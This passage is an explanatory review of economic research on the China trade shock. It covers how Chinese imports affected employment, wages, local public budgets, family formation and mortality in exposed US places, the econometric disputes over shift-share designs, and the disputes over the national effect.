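They also checked whether the exposed places had already been declining before Chinese imports surged. If so, these places should have been losing factory jobs in the 1970s and 1980s. In the 1970s these places did better than others, and in the 1980s they did very slightly worse, by an amount that could easily be chance. This is decent evidence against a long-run decline, although the change from better to slightly worse to much worse after 1990 does look a bit like a slide that began earlier.

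### What happened to the exposed places

An extra $1,000 per worker is roughly the gap between a commuting zone at the 75th percentile of exposure and one at the 25th from 2000 to 2007. For each extra $1,000, a place with 100,000 people aged 16 to 64 changed as follows, compared with a less exposed place:

| Status | Change in number of people |
|---|---|
| Working in manufacturing | −596 |
| Working elsewhere | −178 (could be zero) |
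| Unemployed | +221 |
| Neither working nor looking for work | +553 |

The employment rate therefore fell by 0.77 percentage points. The unemployment rate leaves out nearly three-quarters of the people who stopped working. About one in ten of those who stopped working went onto federal disability insurance. The furniture town, with almost $2,000 more exposure than the food town, would end up with about 1,530 fewer people in work. The same arithmetic implies an employment rate 2.4 points lower in Providence than in Orlando after seven years.

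The most surprising result in the table is that, for people who had not been to college, employers outside manufacturing cut about as many jobs as the factories did, probably because local spending fell. For people who had been to college, jobs outside manufacturing increased slightly. The old models predicted a large increase, with shops, hospitals and builders taking on the former factory workers. Overall, the employment rate fell by 1.11 percentage points for people without any college and 0.42 points for the rest.

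Average weekly pay fell by 0.76 percent, or about $6 on an $800 wage. The fall was in jobs outside manufacturing. Factory pay did not detectably change, but that may only be because factories let their lower-paid workers go first, which raises the average for those who remain.

Household earnings fell by $549 a year per working-age adult. Government benefits rose by $58 per resident, or about $90 per working-age adult, which replaced about a sixth of the loss. Almost none of the increase in benefits came through Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports. It paid an extra 23 cents per resident, while disability insurance paid an extra $8.40.

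Finally, people do not seem to have moved away. After adjusting for region and the makeup of the local workforce, Autor and colleagues found no significant effect on the working-age population. This became one of the study's best-known results because it contradicts Blanchard and Katz, but it is also one of the least precise. The margin of error includes a population loss of 1.5 percent, or 1,500 people in a place of 100,000, about twice the number who lost work. Still, the rise in people without work almost exactly matches the fall in jobs, which would be unlikely if many had moved away.

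It is hard to judge how long these effects lasted from data that stop in 2007. In a later review, *The China shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson concluded that wages and labour-force participation stayed low for at least a decade after the shock began.

### Following the workers

*Trade Adjustment* (2014), by Autor, Dorn and colleagues, followed individual workers using Social Security earnings records for a random 1 percent of American workers. Its main sample was 508,129 people with steady jobs from 1988 to 1991. The study assigned each person the import growth of the industry that employed them in 1991, even if they later left it, and added up their earnings from 1992 to 2007.

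They then compared a manufacturing worker in a more exposed industry (at the 75th percentile) with one in a less exposed industry (at the 25th). The two worked in the same broad sector and were alike in age, past pay, time with the employer and size of firm. Over the sixteen years, the more exposed worker's total earnings were lower by 46 percent of one year's starting pay. Hardly any of this gap came from entire years without work, which added up to only about two weeks. Mostly, people earned less in the years they worked, through a mix of lower pay, shorter hours and months between jobs that annual records can't separate.

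An average loss of half a year's pay over sixteen years sounds bearable. It conceals an enormous difference between low-paid and high-paid workers, here in multiples of one year's starting pay:

| Starting pay, compared with people of the same age | At the original employer | At later employers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | −0.59 | −0.63 | −1.22 |
| Middle third | −0.57 | −0.10 | −0.66 |
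| Highest third | −0.61 | +0.60 | −0.01 |

All three groups lost about the same amount in earnings at their original firm. The highest-paid workers made up the loss at other employers, mostly outside manufacturing, while the lowest-paid lost as much again after leaving.

One reason is that low-paid workers who left one factory tended to find work in another, often in an industry that Chinese imports were about to hit as well. Autor and colleagues calculate that, among all workers, the link between a person's exposure in 1991 and in 2007 would have been 60 percent weaker if everyone who changed jobs had gone somewhere safe from Chinese competition. Staying in manufacturing may still have been a reasonable choice for low-paid workers, because factory jobs may have paid them more than anything else available, even as factory wages shrank.

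Workers who had been with their employer for less than five years lost about a full year's pay, while those with longer service lost only 12 percent of a year's pay. Older research on displacement found that long-serving workers had the most to lose. These findings can both be true because the Pennsylvania study followed people who had lost their jobs, while the 2014 study followed everyone in an exposed industry, including the many long-serving workers whose seniority protected them from layoffs.

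The losses also accelerated as imports grew faster. About three-quarters of the growth in exposure to imports came after 1999, and workers in the sample lost nearly twice as much income from 2001 to 2007 as in the nine years before. Disability benefits replaced about 5 percent of the lost income. There was little sign that workers moved to another region in response.

These estimates come from comparing similar workers in different industries. If Chinese imports lowered pay for everyone with a factory worker's skills, including people who never worked in an exposed industry, the estimates would not include that loss.

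### Suppliers, local spending and total jobs lost

When a furniture factory closes, it also stops buying timber, varnish and trucking. In *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2016) tried to count the jobs that suppliers lose as a result. They first estimated that, in industries competing directly with Chinese goods, 560,000 fewer manufacturing jobs would have been lost between 1999 and 2011 if China's share of the American market had stopped growing. Manufacturing employment fell from 17.2 million to 11.4 million over those years, so this direct effect accounts for only about a tenth of the decline.

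They then traced the shock back to suppliers, using national accounts of what each industry buys from the others. Iron ore mining, for example, sells 83 percent of its output to manufacturers, mostly steel mills, so a mine can lose business to China without competing with Chinese products directly. Including suppliers, and their own suppliers, raises the estimated loss to 985,000 jobs in manufacturing and 1.98 million in the whole economy. The effect on customers is harder to predict, because a firm may suffer when its American supplier closes or gain from cheaper Chinese parts. The estimates of this effect were too unstable to use.

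Supply-chain estimates leave out the further jobs lost when displaced workers spend less locally, and the losses offset when growing firms hire those workers. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated the combined effect by comparing commuting zones, as in the 2013 study. They expected industries that do not compete with China to grow in the exposed places, but found almost no sign of it. They estimated a total of 2.4 million jobs lost using this method.

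| Jobs lost to Chinese imports, 1999 to 2011 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing industries that compete directly | 560,000 |
| All manufacturing, including suppliers | 985,000 |
| Whole economy, including suppliers | 1.98 million |
| Estimate from comparing local labour markets | 2.4 million |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count many jobs twice. The last two come from different methods. The local method includes lost local spending but misses suppliers in distant towns, while the supply-chain method does the reverse. Heavily exposed manufacturers kept cutting jobs rapidly after the competitive pressure eased, according to NBER's *Import Competition and the Great U.S. Employment Sag* (2014), a summary of the working paper.

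Another estimate, from the 2013 study, is a loss of 1.53 million manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2007, with 982,000 of them after 2000. It counts only about half of the growth in imports, the part attributable to China's own improvement as a producer. On that basis, China explains about a quarter of the fall in manufacturing jobs after 2000. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025), in *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, repeat the figure of one quarter but give the loss from 2000 to 2007 as 1.5 to 2 million. Manufacturing lost about 3.2 million jobs in those seven years, and a quarter of that is only 800,000, so the 2025 figures are inconsistent and the 2013 estimate is safer to quote.

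All of the totals built from local comparisons treat a relative effect as a national one, which economists still dispute.

### The argument over shift-share designs

The exposure formula is a shift-share design. The shifts are the national changes in imports in each industry, and the shares are each town's mix of industries. Dozens of studies used the same design for other questions, and between about 2018 and 2022 three groups of econometricians examined when it can be trusted.

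Adão, Kolesár and Morales (2019), in *Shift-Share Designs*, challenged the 2013 study's margins of error. The study allowed for places in the same state being affected by the same economic changes. But two furniture towns a thousand miles apart also share such changes, since anything besides Chinese imports that affects the furniture industry affects both. Treating the towns as independent makes a result look more certain than it is. To measure the problem, Adão and colleagues generated random industry shocks that had no real effect and ran the usual analysis on actual American employment data. Standard tests should have found a false effect 5 percent of the time, but they found one up to 55 percent of the time.

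That alarming number rightly changed how economists do this work. Correcting the margins of error widens the range of plausible effects for the main China result, but the fall in manufacturing employment is still clearly distinguishable from zero. The original employment estimate was six times its standard error, which left plenty of room for the standard error to grow, while the wage estimate was only three times its standard error and had much less room.

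Goldsmith-Pinkham, Sorkin and Swift (2020), in *Bartik Instruments*, showed that the method amounts to using the towns' industry mixes themselves as the instrument. On this reading, the comparison is valid only if the furniture town and the food town would have fared equally well without China. They also found that a few industries, including toys and computers, influence the China estimates far more than the rest. The influence of computers is a concern because places that make them are unusual. San Jose, in Silicon Valley, was the most exposed large commuting zone in both periods, and it had its own technology crash in 2001. If that crash were driving the results, leaving out computers should have shrunk the estimate, but in the 2013 study it made the estimate larger.

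Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2022), in *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs*, showed that the estimates can be valid however much towns differ, provided that the shifts are as good as random. This means that, across many industries, China's gains must be unrelated to whatever else was about to happen to those industries in America. This condition suits the China shock better, since the method relies on the changes having come from China. But it requires an adjustment that the 2013 study had made only in part. Places with more manufacturing automatically get more exposure, and both Chinese imports and the general decline of American manufacturing sped up after 2000. Unless the analysis lets the effect of having a lot of manufacturing differ between the two periods, it attributes some of that general decline to China. With this correction, the estimated effect on manufacturing employment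 falls by roughly half but remains distinguishable from zero.

The evidence supports the conclusion that Chinese imports reduced factory employment in exposed places, but it is much less certain that the loss was 596 jobs per 100,000 rather than 300. If the true figure is lower than 596, any national total based on it is too high.

The worker records and the industry estimates offer some protection against this problem because neither depends on dividing imports among towns. The 2014 study measures a person's exposure by that of their industry, and the estimate of 560,000 direct job losses comes from comparing industries. Both point in the same direction as the local results. But all three studies use Chinese sales to other rich countries as the instrument. If machines were shrinking the same industries across the rich world at the same time, some of the damage attributed to China in all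 three would be due to machines.

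## The dispute over the national effect, 2014 to 2024

By 2016 economists had good evidence that Chinese imports had hurt the places most exposed to them. In a review that year, Autor and colleagues concluded that offsetting job gains in other industries had not yet appeared. Critics replied that comparing places could never reveal gains that reached the whole country. Economists have since argued over how many jobs the United States lost in total, if any, and whether Americans were better off on average.

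### Why comparing places cannot give a total

Two hypothetical regions, East and West, have equal populations and the same employment rate. Imports from China then grow by $3,000 per worker in East and $1,000 per worker in West, and a few years later East's employment rate is 1.5 percentage points lower than West's. Imports grew by $2,000 more per worker in East, so a researcher estimates that each additional $1,000 per worker lowers the employment rate by 0.75 percentage points.

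To turn this into a national total, the researcher must assume a region with no exposure would feel no effect. On that assumption, East has lost 2.25 points, West 0.75 and the country 1.5. But China's rise may also have affected both regions equally, for example through cheaper parts or lost spending.

| Effect common to both regions | East | West | Country | Gap between regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
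| None | −2.25 | −0.75 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gain of 1.5 points | −0.75 | +0.75 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Loss of 0.5 points | −2.75 | −1.25 | −2.0 | 1.5 |

The gap is the same in every row because subtracting one region's employment change from the other's cancels any effect common to both. The researcher can't recover that common effect from the actual employment changes in East and West either, because a housing boom or a recession also affects both regions, and the comparison can't separate those effects from China's.

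Caliendo and Parro (2022), in *Lessons from U.S.-China Trade Relations*, calculate that exposure grew by $1,839 per worker from 2000 to 2007. At the 2013 study's rate of 0.596 points per $1,000, that would have cut manufacturing employment by 1.1 percent of the working-age population, about 55 percent of the actual decline, if the least exposed places felt no effect. The 2013 study's lower figure of about a quarter needs the same assumption. AEI's *You Autor Know* argues that people have widely misread these local findings as national ones, partly because of claims in the papers themselves. This criticism is fair for the job totals, but it also applies to several of the estimates that critics prefer.

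American factories lost about 3 million jobs between the 2001 recession and 2004 and about 2 million more in the recession of 2007 to 2009, while China's share of the American market for manufactured goods rose steadily from about 2 percent in 2000 to 6 percent in 2010. Bertrand (2021) questioned how much of the overall decline the China shock could explain, but accepted that it may have done lasting damage to some communities. Steadily growing competition can still cause sudden job losses if firms keep weak plants open until a recession, so the timing doesn't settle how much of the decline the China shock caused.

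### Cheaper goods

Comparing places misses the most obvious gain, lower prices, because goods like toasters cost about the same across the country. Jaravel and Sager (2019), in *What are the Price Effects of Trade*, measured this gain using the individual price records behind the US consumer price index. They compared products whose imports from China grew a lot with products whose imports from China grew little.

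To isolate China's part, they used two methods. The first, as in the 2013 study, used China's sales to eight other rich countries. The second used the American decision in 2000 to rule out a return to high tariffs on Chinese goods, which removed a bigger risk for some products than for others. When China's share of the market for a product rose by one percentage point, the product's price fell by 1.44 percent on the first method, 2.23 percent on the second, and 1.91 percent with both together. Prices did not fall similarly in France, which had not changed its policy.

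This effect is surprisingly large. Between 44 and 85 percent of it, depending on the method, came from goods made in the United States. American production costs had not fallen nearly enough to explain that, so Jaravel and Sager attribute most of it to American firms lowering their markups, the margin they add to their costs, in response to cheaper rivals.

They calculate that by 2007 the lower prices were worth about $1,500 a year to an average household. They also put the benefit to consumers at about $411,000 for each displaced job, roughly ten times a year's average pay. Both figures come from comparing products, so they leave out anything that moved all prices together, just as the job estimates leave out anything that moved employment everywhere. The figure per job also counts only the jobs lost in competing industries. The United States had about 116 million households in 2007, so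 $1,500 each comes to $174 billion. Dividing that by the 2.4 million jobs in Acemoglu and colleagues' broadest estimate gives about $72,000 per job, still well above a year's pay. Lower markups also move money from firms' owners to their customers, so Americans lost some of these gains through the shares they owned.

Other estimates are smaller. Dorn and Levell found price effects in Britain about half as large. According to the Independent Institute, Bai and Stumpner used records of household purchases and found that trade with China lowered inflation in the goods they covered by 0.19 points a year, with similar effects for rich and poor households. Jaravel and Sager found much bigger price falls in the products that people without degrees tend to buy. Their data were broader, since Bai and Stumpner's records cover packaged goods that make up only about a tenth of spending.

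### Jobs gained elsewhere

Trade can also create jobs, both in firms that export and in firms that buy cheaper parts. Caliendo and Parro review two studies of exports. Feenstra, Ma and Xu applied the 2013 method to exports as well as imports and found that employment grew in the industries with the most new export business. Feenstra and Sasahara traced exports through the supply chain and found that the exports may have created many jobs, mostly in services. Both studies count American exports to the whole world, so they are better evidence about trade in general than about China. Only a small part of those exports went to China, and the United States would presumably have sold most of the rest without the China shock.

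Cheap parts are more directly relevant, though Acemoglu and colleagues couldn't measure their effect reliably. In a 2018 paper, Zhi Wang and co-authors included this effect in the local comparison and found, contrary to the earlier studies, that trade with China raised local employment overall, mainly through service firms that buy Chinese inputs. Input-output accounts show what one industry buys from another, but not which local firm buys which part, so the estimates depend a good deal on how researchers fill that gap.

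*The China Shock Revisited* (Bloom, Handley and colleagues, 2024) used much better data on firms. It compared commuting zones from 1997 to 2007 using confidential Census records of private non-farm workplaces, each linked to the company that owned it. Like the 2013 study, it found that exposed places lost factory jobs, but it also found that they gained enough service jobs, on average, to make up for the loss. The estimated net effect on total employment was slightly positive, but the true effect could easily be zero.

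Many of the job gains and losses happened inside the same companies. About 80 percent of the lost factory jobs were in firms that were adding service jobs, though often somewhere else. About 40 percent were at workplaces that stayed open but changed their main activity. A typical case would be a plant that stops making electrical equipment and instead designs, markets and distributes it. The Census then counts everyone who still works there as a service worker. Such plants usually also cut jobs, so the factory job losses are not only a result of reclassification. The records don't follow individuals, but laid-off machine operators are unlikely to have become product designers.

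The average combines very different effects in places with more and fewer college graduates. Bloom and colleagues separated the 143 commuting zones with the most college graduates, mainly on the coasts and around big cities, from 325 zones with fewer graduates and a lot of manufacturing, mainly in the Midwest and South. The table shows the effect of each group's average exposure, as a percentage of all local jobs per year.

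| | Many graduates | Few graduates, much manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Factory jobs | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Service jobs | +0.74 | +0.29 |
| All jobs | +0.53 | +0.08 (could be zero) |

Almost all the plants that switched to services were in areas with many graduates. Elsewhere, most factory job losses came from firms closing or cutting staff. The finding about services has held up better than the one about factories. An earlier draft of *The Impact of Chinese Trade on U.S. Employment* (Bloom, Handley and colleagues, 2019) reported that factory losses were limited in areas with many graduates. In the 2024 version, a given amount of exposure leads to greater factory job losses in those areas than in others.

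Bloom and colleagues start from the 2013 study's methods and change them one at a time to explain why their results differ. They adopt newer industry codes, measure imports against the size of the market instead of the number of workers, and then change the years. The effect on service jobs goes from slightly negative to roughly zero to slightly positive, and becomes clearly positive only when they measure change over the single decade from 1997 to 2007. They report similar results for other periods in further checks, and say that neither set of choices is necessarily right or wrong. The sign of the effect on services therefore depends partly on choices about which reasonable people disagree.

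One of their last results narrows the disagreement. When they use surveys of where people live instead of records of where jobs are, the employment rate falls in exposed places and more people are unemployed or out of the labour force, much as in the 2013 study. They think the most likely explanation is commuting. Exposed cities such as San Jose and Los Angeles gained service jobs, but people from outside the area took many of them, so a place could gain jobs while fewer of its residents worked. The discrepancy between the two data sources comes entirely from areas with many graduates.

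Bloom and colleagues still compare places, so the effect common to all of them drops out of their results too.

### Modelling the whole country

Recovering the common effect takes a model of how regions trade with one another and how workers move between them. In a large family of trade models, the national gain follows from a short formula:

gain in real income ≈ −(1 / *γθ*) × change in ln *λ*

Here *λ* is the share of a country's spending that goes to its own goods, *θ* measures how readily buyers switch when prices change, and *γ* is the share of a product's value that its maker adds rather than buys from suppliers. If *λ* falls from 90 to 89 percent, with *θ* at 4 and *γ* at 0.5, real income rises by 0.56 percent. The gain is small because the country still makes most of what it buys. Using this approach, Caliendo and Parro put America's gain from trade between 1995 and 2011 at 3.39 percent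 of income and attribute 17 percent of that gain to China, or about 0.6 percent of income. The formula leaves out unemployment and the cost of changing jobs.

The model in *Trade and Labor Market Dynamics* (Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro, 2019) includes the cost of moving between industries and states. It divides the United States into more than a thousand labour markets, each consisting of one industry in one state. Every quarter, workers decide whether to stay, move to another market, or stop working. The economists first calculate how much Chinese productivity must have grown to produce the rise in imports from 2000 to 2007. They then run the model for those years without that growth and compare the two results.

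In Caliendo and colleagues' model, the China shock eliminates 0.55 million manufacturing jobs, about 16 percent of the decline over those years, and raises average welfare by 0.2 percent. Welfare effects in individual labour markets range from a loss of about 0.8 percent to a gain of about 1 percent. Real wages fall at first in 47 percent of the markets, but only 4 percent are worse off in the long run, because workers eventually move to better jobs.

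*The Impact of Trade on Labor Market Dynamics* (Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro, 2015) estimated a loss of about 1 million jobs and a long-run gain of 6.7 percent. A 2016 version, whose abstract appears in *Must-read* (DeLong, 2016), lowered the job loss to 0.8 million. The estimated long-run gain shrank from 6.7 percent to 0.2 percent between drafts, which is a reason to treat any single figure from such a model as provisional.

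The estimated national effect depends heavily on what a model assumes about joblessness. In the 2019 model, wages adjust until everyone who wants a job at the going rate has one, and people without jobs have chosen to stay at home. Cheaper Chinese parts help service firms expand, which draws people into work, so the shock lowers the share of people without jobs by 0.22 percentage points. The states most exposed to imports still do worse than the others, as in the local studies. This is the second row of the table for East and West, where a common gain outweighs the losses in the exposed places. That gain comes from the model's assumptions about how the economy works, and the local data can't confirm it. Rodríguez-Clare, Ulate and Vásquez instead assumed that employers can't easily cut wages in dollar terms, and their model can reproduce the rise in unemployment that the 2013 study found.

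Galle, Rodríguez-Clare and Yi assumed that workers can't leave their region and can change industries only with difficulty. The average gain in their model is 0.22 percent, almost the same as when workers can move, but the differences between places are larger. Adão, Arkolakis and Esposito made it costly for regions to trade with each other and let firms gain or lose productivity as the industry around them grows or shrinks. In their model, the China shock lowered average real income by 0.35 percent rather than raising it.

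The models also predict much smaller gains from lower prices than Jaravel and Sager found. For a household that spends $50,000 a year, a gain of 0.2 percent is worth $100, compared with their $1,500. The $100 is net of lost earnings, but most of the difference arises because the models predict smaller price declines. Standard models hold markups fixed, and with the usual value of *θ* they predict that prices fall by only about 0.25 percent for each point of market share that China gains. Jaravel and Sager measured a decline nearly eight times as large.

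### How many places lost outright

In their 2021 paper, Autor and colleagues accepted that the country had gained slightly from trade with China, but argued that the models greatly understate how unevenly the shock fell. They estimated how exposure affected income per person between 2000 and 2019, then applied that estimate to each commuting zone. The standard deviation of the income changes, a measure of how widely places differ, was 1.22 percentage points, compared with 0.31 in Galle and colleagues' model.

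If places differ that much and the average gain is small, many must have ended up worse off. Autor and colleagues counted the commuting zones whose losses exceeded the national gain, under three assumptions about the size of that gain.

| Assumed national gain | Commuting zones that lost | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 percent (as in the models) | 223 | 32.8 percent |
| 0.44 percent (double that) | 173 | 15.9 percent |
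| 1.25 percent (from Jaravel and Sager's lower estimate) | 82 | 6.3 percent |

Even the last row represents about 18 million people. The count has weaknesses. The estimated effect on income just misses the usual standard of statistical significance, although the estimates that end between 2014 and 2018 are larger and clearer. The count also covers import growth up to 2012, while the models stop at 2007, so some of the fourfold difference comes from a bigger shock. It treats prices as equal everywhere, although rents tend to fall in declining towns, which lowers tenants' living costs. The 1.25 percent gain, however, comes from prices alone, so if Chinese imports also lowered average money incomes, more places lost than the table shows.

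Correcting these problems would change the number of places that lost, but probably not to zero. In the worst-hit 5 percent of commuting zones, income per person fell behind the national average by at least 2.23 percent. Prices would have had to fall by more than that to leave all of these places better off, and even Jaravel and Sager's estimate of the fall is much smaller.

### What a positive average leaves out

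The critics have established that nobody has measured a national loss of 2.4 million jobs, but not that the true figure is zero, because their own estimates either come from local comparisons or depend on assumptions about who can find work. There is less doubt about manufacturing alone, since more than half a million factory jobs disappear even in the model that treats joblessness most optimistically. Autor and colleagues have made a strong case that some places lost outright, and Bloom and colleagues' results for the Midwest and South give little reason to doubt it.

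Economists often call a change beneficial if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. By this test, Jaravel and Sager's price gains look large enough. Paying all 2.4 million workers in the broadest estimate $40,000 a year would cost $96 billion, a little over half of the $174 billion that consumers saved. But the test doesn't require the winners to actually pay, and IZA World of Labor's *Trade and labor markets* concludes that the programmes meant to help workers adjust to trade are too small to matter economically. A laid-off furniture worker in Hickory paid less for a toaster, as everyone else did, but received little or nothing from what shoppers in Houston saved.

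## Families, health, public budgets and votes in the affected places

Cheaper Chinese goods helped shoppers everywhere, but where factories closed, the losses from the China shock spread from workers' pay to local businesses, house prices and tax revenue. Researchers have measured many of these effects, mainly by comparing harder-hit places with less affected ones.

### From lost pay to a smaller public budget

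Suppose a plant closes and its workers lose $40 million a year in pay. If a quarter of each lost dollar would have become pay for others in town, such as waiters and roofers, those people lose $10 million. They then spend less, which costs their neighbours another $2.5 million. Each further loss is a quarter the size of the last, so the total loss levels off at $53.3 million. Government benefits, which replaced about a sixth of lost earnings in the 2013 study, would lower that only to $50.5 million.

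Evidence for this first step is mixed. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2019), in *When Work Disappears*, studied adults aged 18 to 39 and found that where Chinese imports cut men's factory employment by 1.0 percentage points, men's total employment fell by 1.5 points. About a third of the lost jobs were outside manufacturing, although some were probably at suppliers such as mines. Feler and Senses, in *Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods*, found that an extra $1,000 of imports per worker, roughly the gap between a more and a less exposed commuting zone, reduced the number of workplaces with 50 to 499 staff by 1.9 percent and the number of larger ones by 2.9 percent. The number with fewer than 50 staff did not detectably change. Small shops may have survived on lower takings, but these figures don't show widespread closures.

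House prices fell more sharply. The same $1,000 lowered the value of the median home by 5.4 percent, or about $7,660, and lowered rents by $187 a year. Renters gained from this, but owners lost part of their savings, and any who wanted to leave had to sell cheaply and buy somewhere more expensive. Income statistics leave out this loss because they don't count changes in home values.

American local governments raise about 61 percent of their revenue themselves, and property taxes make up about 80 percent of their tax revenue. When house prices fall, officials usually raise the effective tax rate, often by being slow to lower their valuations. Feler and Senses cite an estimate that the higher rate offsets about 60 percent of the change in prices. A 5.4 percent fall in prices would then cut property tax revenue by only about 2 percent, but owners would pay a higher rate on a less valuable house.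 Total tax revenue per resident actually fell by 1.7 percent. About half of that fall was in property tax, and most of the rest was in sales, income and vehicle taxes.

| Per resident, except crime | Effect of an extra $1,000 of imports per worker |
|---|---|
| Revenue from local sources | −2.9 percent |
| Spending on education | −0.9 percent |
| Spending on public transport | −2.4 percent |
| Spending on public housing | −6.8 percent |
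| Spending on public welfare | −7.7 percent |
| Spending on police and fire services | no clear change |
| Property crime rate | +3.5 percent |

Most of these places did not cut their budgets outright. Education spending per child rose by almost two-thirds nationally between 1990 and 2007, after inflation, but by less in exposed places. The effect on schools was small, about 0.2 more pupils per teacher on an average of about 14. Welfare and housing suffered much more, while the number of poor households was growing. Violent crime did not detectably change.

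Transfers from other levels of government, most of which come from the state, did not change on average, so they did not make up the shortfall. The formulas for these transfers depend on population and on poverty in census years, so the transfers don't respond automatically when a town's revenue falls. If imports had also hit the rest of the state, transfers to the town fell because the state was short of money too.

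Wang, Spreen and Yang (2022), in *A Replication of "Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods"*, repeated the analysis with different samples and found broadly the same results. They add that much of the reduction was in spending on fixed assets, such as buildings and roads, and that exposed governments lost more of their cash and investments. Delaying a new school roof does less immediate harm than dismissing teachers, but people who were children when the factory closed will later pay part of the cost.

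Weaker services may then keep employers and young people away, but this is less certain. Feler and Senses argue that skilled workers and growing industries look for good public services, but they don't test whether the cuts deterred anyone. Autor and colleagues' 2025 essay reports that exposed places lost factory workers through migration because fewer moved in, not because more moved out. A shortage of jobs could explain the drop in arrivals even if weaker schools had no effect.

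### Marriage and children

The sociologist William Julius Wilson argued in the 1980s and 1990s that the loss of factory work in American cities left fewer young men in poor Black neighbourhoods with secure jobs, which led to fewer marriages and more children growing up with one parent. The economist Gary Becker had earlier proposed a related theory that couples gain from marriage partly because one spouse can concentrate on earning and the other on the home. If men's pay falls relative to women's, that gain shrinks.

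To test these ideas, Autor, Dorn and Hanson separated shocks to men's jobs from shocks to women's by dividing the growth in Chinese imports in each local industry according to the sex of its workers. If 70 percent of a town's furniture workers were men, 70 percent of the growth in furniture imports counted towards the men's shock and 30 percent towards the women's. The two measures were closely correlated (0.80) but differed enough for the researchers to estimate their effects separately. A shock to men's jobs cut men's factory employment and left women's almost unchanged, and a shock to women's jobs did roughly the opposite.

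The table shows what happened when Chinese imports' share of the American market rose by one percentage point, averaged over all the jobs in a place. The share rose by about that much in a typical decade. In the last two columns, the whole rise falls on the jobs of one sex, which is more extreme than anything that happened. In practice about 60 percent fell on men's jobs.

| Change in percentage points, except births | Actual mix of jobs | All on men's jobs | All on women's jobs |
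|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 18 to 39 who are married | −0.95 | −3.57 | +2.03 |
| Births per 1,000 women aged 20 to 39 | −1.5 | −4.7 | +2.0 |
| Mothers who are unmarried | +0.52 (could be zero) | +3.28 | −2.62 |
| Children in poor households | +0.61 | +2.13 | −1.12 (could be zero) |

Job losses among men and job losses among women had opposite effects on marriage, which is the best evidence that the job losses caused these changes. If exposed places had simply been in general decline, marriage should have fallen in both cases. But the results can't separate Wilson's theory from Becker's, because men's earnings fell both in absolute terms and relative to women's.

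Fewer marriages are not necessarily a loss, since some of the women who married after losing their jobs may have done so because they couldn't afford to live alone. The rise in child poverty is more clearly a harm. The share of women who had never married rose by 1.16 percentage points, while the share with children at home fell by only 0.66, so a larger share of children had unmarried mothers. In 1990, 47 percent of children living with a single parent and no partner were poor, compared with 9 percent of those with married parents. Employment figures don't cover these children, and average earnings don't show who depended on each worker's pay.

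Among people aged 18 to 25, the women who lost work mostly stayed in education, while the share of men who were neither working nor studying rose by 0.66 percentage points more than the same share among women. Employment figures count students without jobs and people who are neither working nor studying as not employed, although their prospects are very different.

When applied to all the growth in Chinese imports from 1990 to 2014, the estimates imply that trade lowered the share of young women who were married by 2.4 percentage points and raised the child poverty rate by 1.6 points. The share who were married actually fell by 16.7 points, and child poverty rose by 4.0 points. By this calculation, most of the decline in marriage had other causes. The calculation assumes, as the national job totals do, that trade had no effect in places with no exposure.

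Bringing the jobs back might not reverse the effects on families. Autor and colleagues cite research that found that births rose in places that benefited from the American fracking boom of the 2000s, but marriage patterns did not change.

### Deaths in manufacturing places

*When Work Disappears* estimates how deaths changed among all adults aged 20 to 39 in affected communities, whereas the Pennsylvania evidence covers only laid-off men. A one-percentage-point rise in Chinese imports' market share led to 64 more deaths per 100,000 men over a decade, relative to women. The normal gap between the sexes was 936. Drug and alcohol poisoning accounted for about 20 of the extra deaths, HIV for 22 and homicide for 14, although the homicide figure is less certain. There was no sign of an increase in suicide.

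*Trade Liberalization and Mortality* (Pierce and Schott, 2018) uses the same policy change as Jaravel and Sager, the American decision in 2000 to rule out a return to high tariffs on Chinese goods. It measures a county's exposure by how far tariffs on its local industries' products could have jumped. The higher rates dated from 1930, so Congress could not have chosen them to suit the industries that were struggling in 2000. The paper follows deaths in 3,122 counties from 1990 to 2013.

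Before 2000, overdose deaths followed similar trends in more and less exposed counties. Afterwards, a county at the 75th percentile of exposure had 2 to 3 more overdose deaths per 100,000 people each year than one at the 25th. The average rate in 2000 was 5 per 100,000. The increase appeared only among white people, and mostly at ages 20 to 54.

Overdoses, suicides and deaths from alcoholic liver disease are often grouped as "deaths of despair", a term from the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton. Pierce and Schott's 2020 paper linked trade exposure to overdoses among whites but found no clear effect on suicide or liver disease. An earlier version had also linked trade exposure to suicide, according to Autor and colleagues. The evidence that trade raised deaths of despair therefore mainly concerns drug overdoses.

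Car plant closures have a clearer starting date. In *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality*, Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues (2019) compared 29 manufacturing counties near a plant that closed with 83 near plants that stayed open. The two groups began with similar death rates and incomes. Five years after a closure, the increase in opioid deaths among adults aged 18 to 65 was 8.6 per 100,000 larger in the counties near a closed plant, with a margin of error of 6. Venkataramani and colleagues call this an 85 percent increase, but 8.6 is 72 percent of the 12 deaths per 100,000 in the counties that kept their plants.

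The increase was largest among white men aged 18 to 34, at 20 per 100,000. Many of them would have been too young to have worked at the plant for long. Death certificates don't give a person's occupation, so nobody can tell from these data how many of the dead had been laid off and how many were neighbours or children of laid-off workers. The 29 counties also belong to only ten commuting zones, so the finding relies on a small number of events.

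Unemployment figures don't show these deaths, and the employment rate can rise when people without work die or move away.

In *Trading Goods for Lives*, Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi (2026) studied the North American Free Trade Agreement of 1994, which exposed some American industries to Mexican competition. Over the next fifteen years, annual deaths rose by 0.68 percent in a place with average exposure, or about seven more in a place that normally had 1,000. In other local slumps, they found that deaths rose when manufacturing jobs disappeared but fell when other jobs did. They calculate that the years of life lost after the agreement outweigh earlier estimates of its national gain. That conclusion depends on the value in money they place on a year of life, but it shows that measuring income alone can miss much of the harm.

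### Job loss or drug supply?

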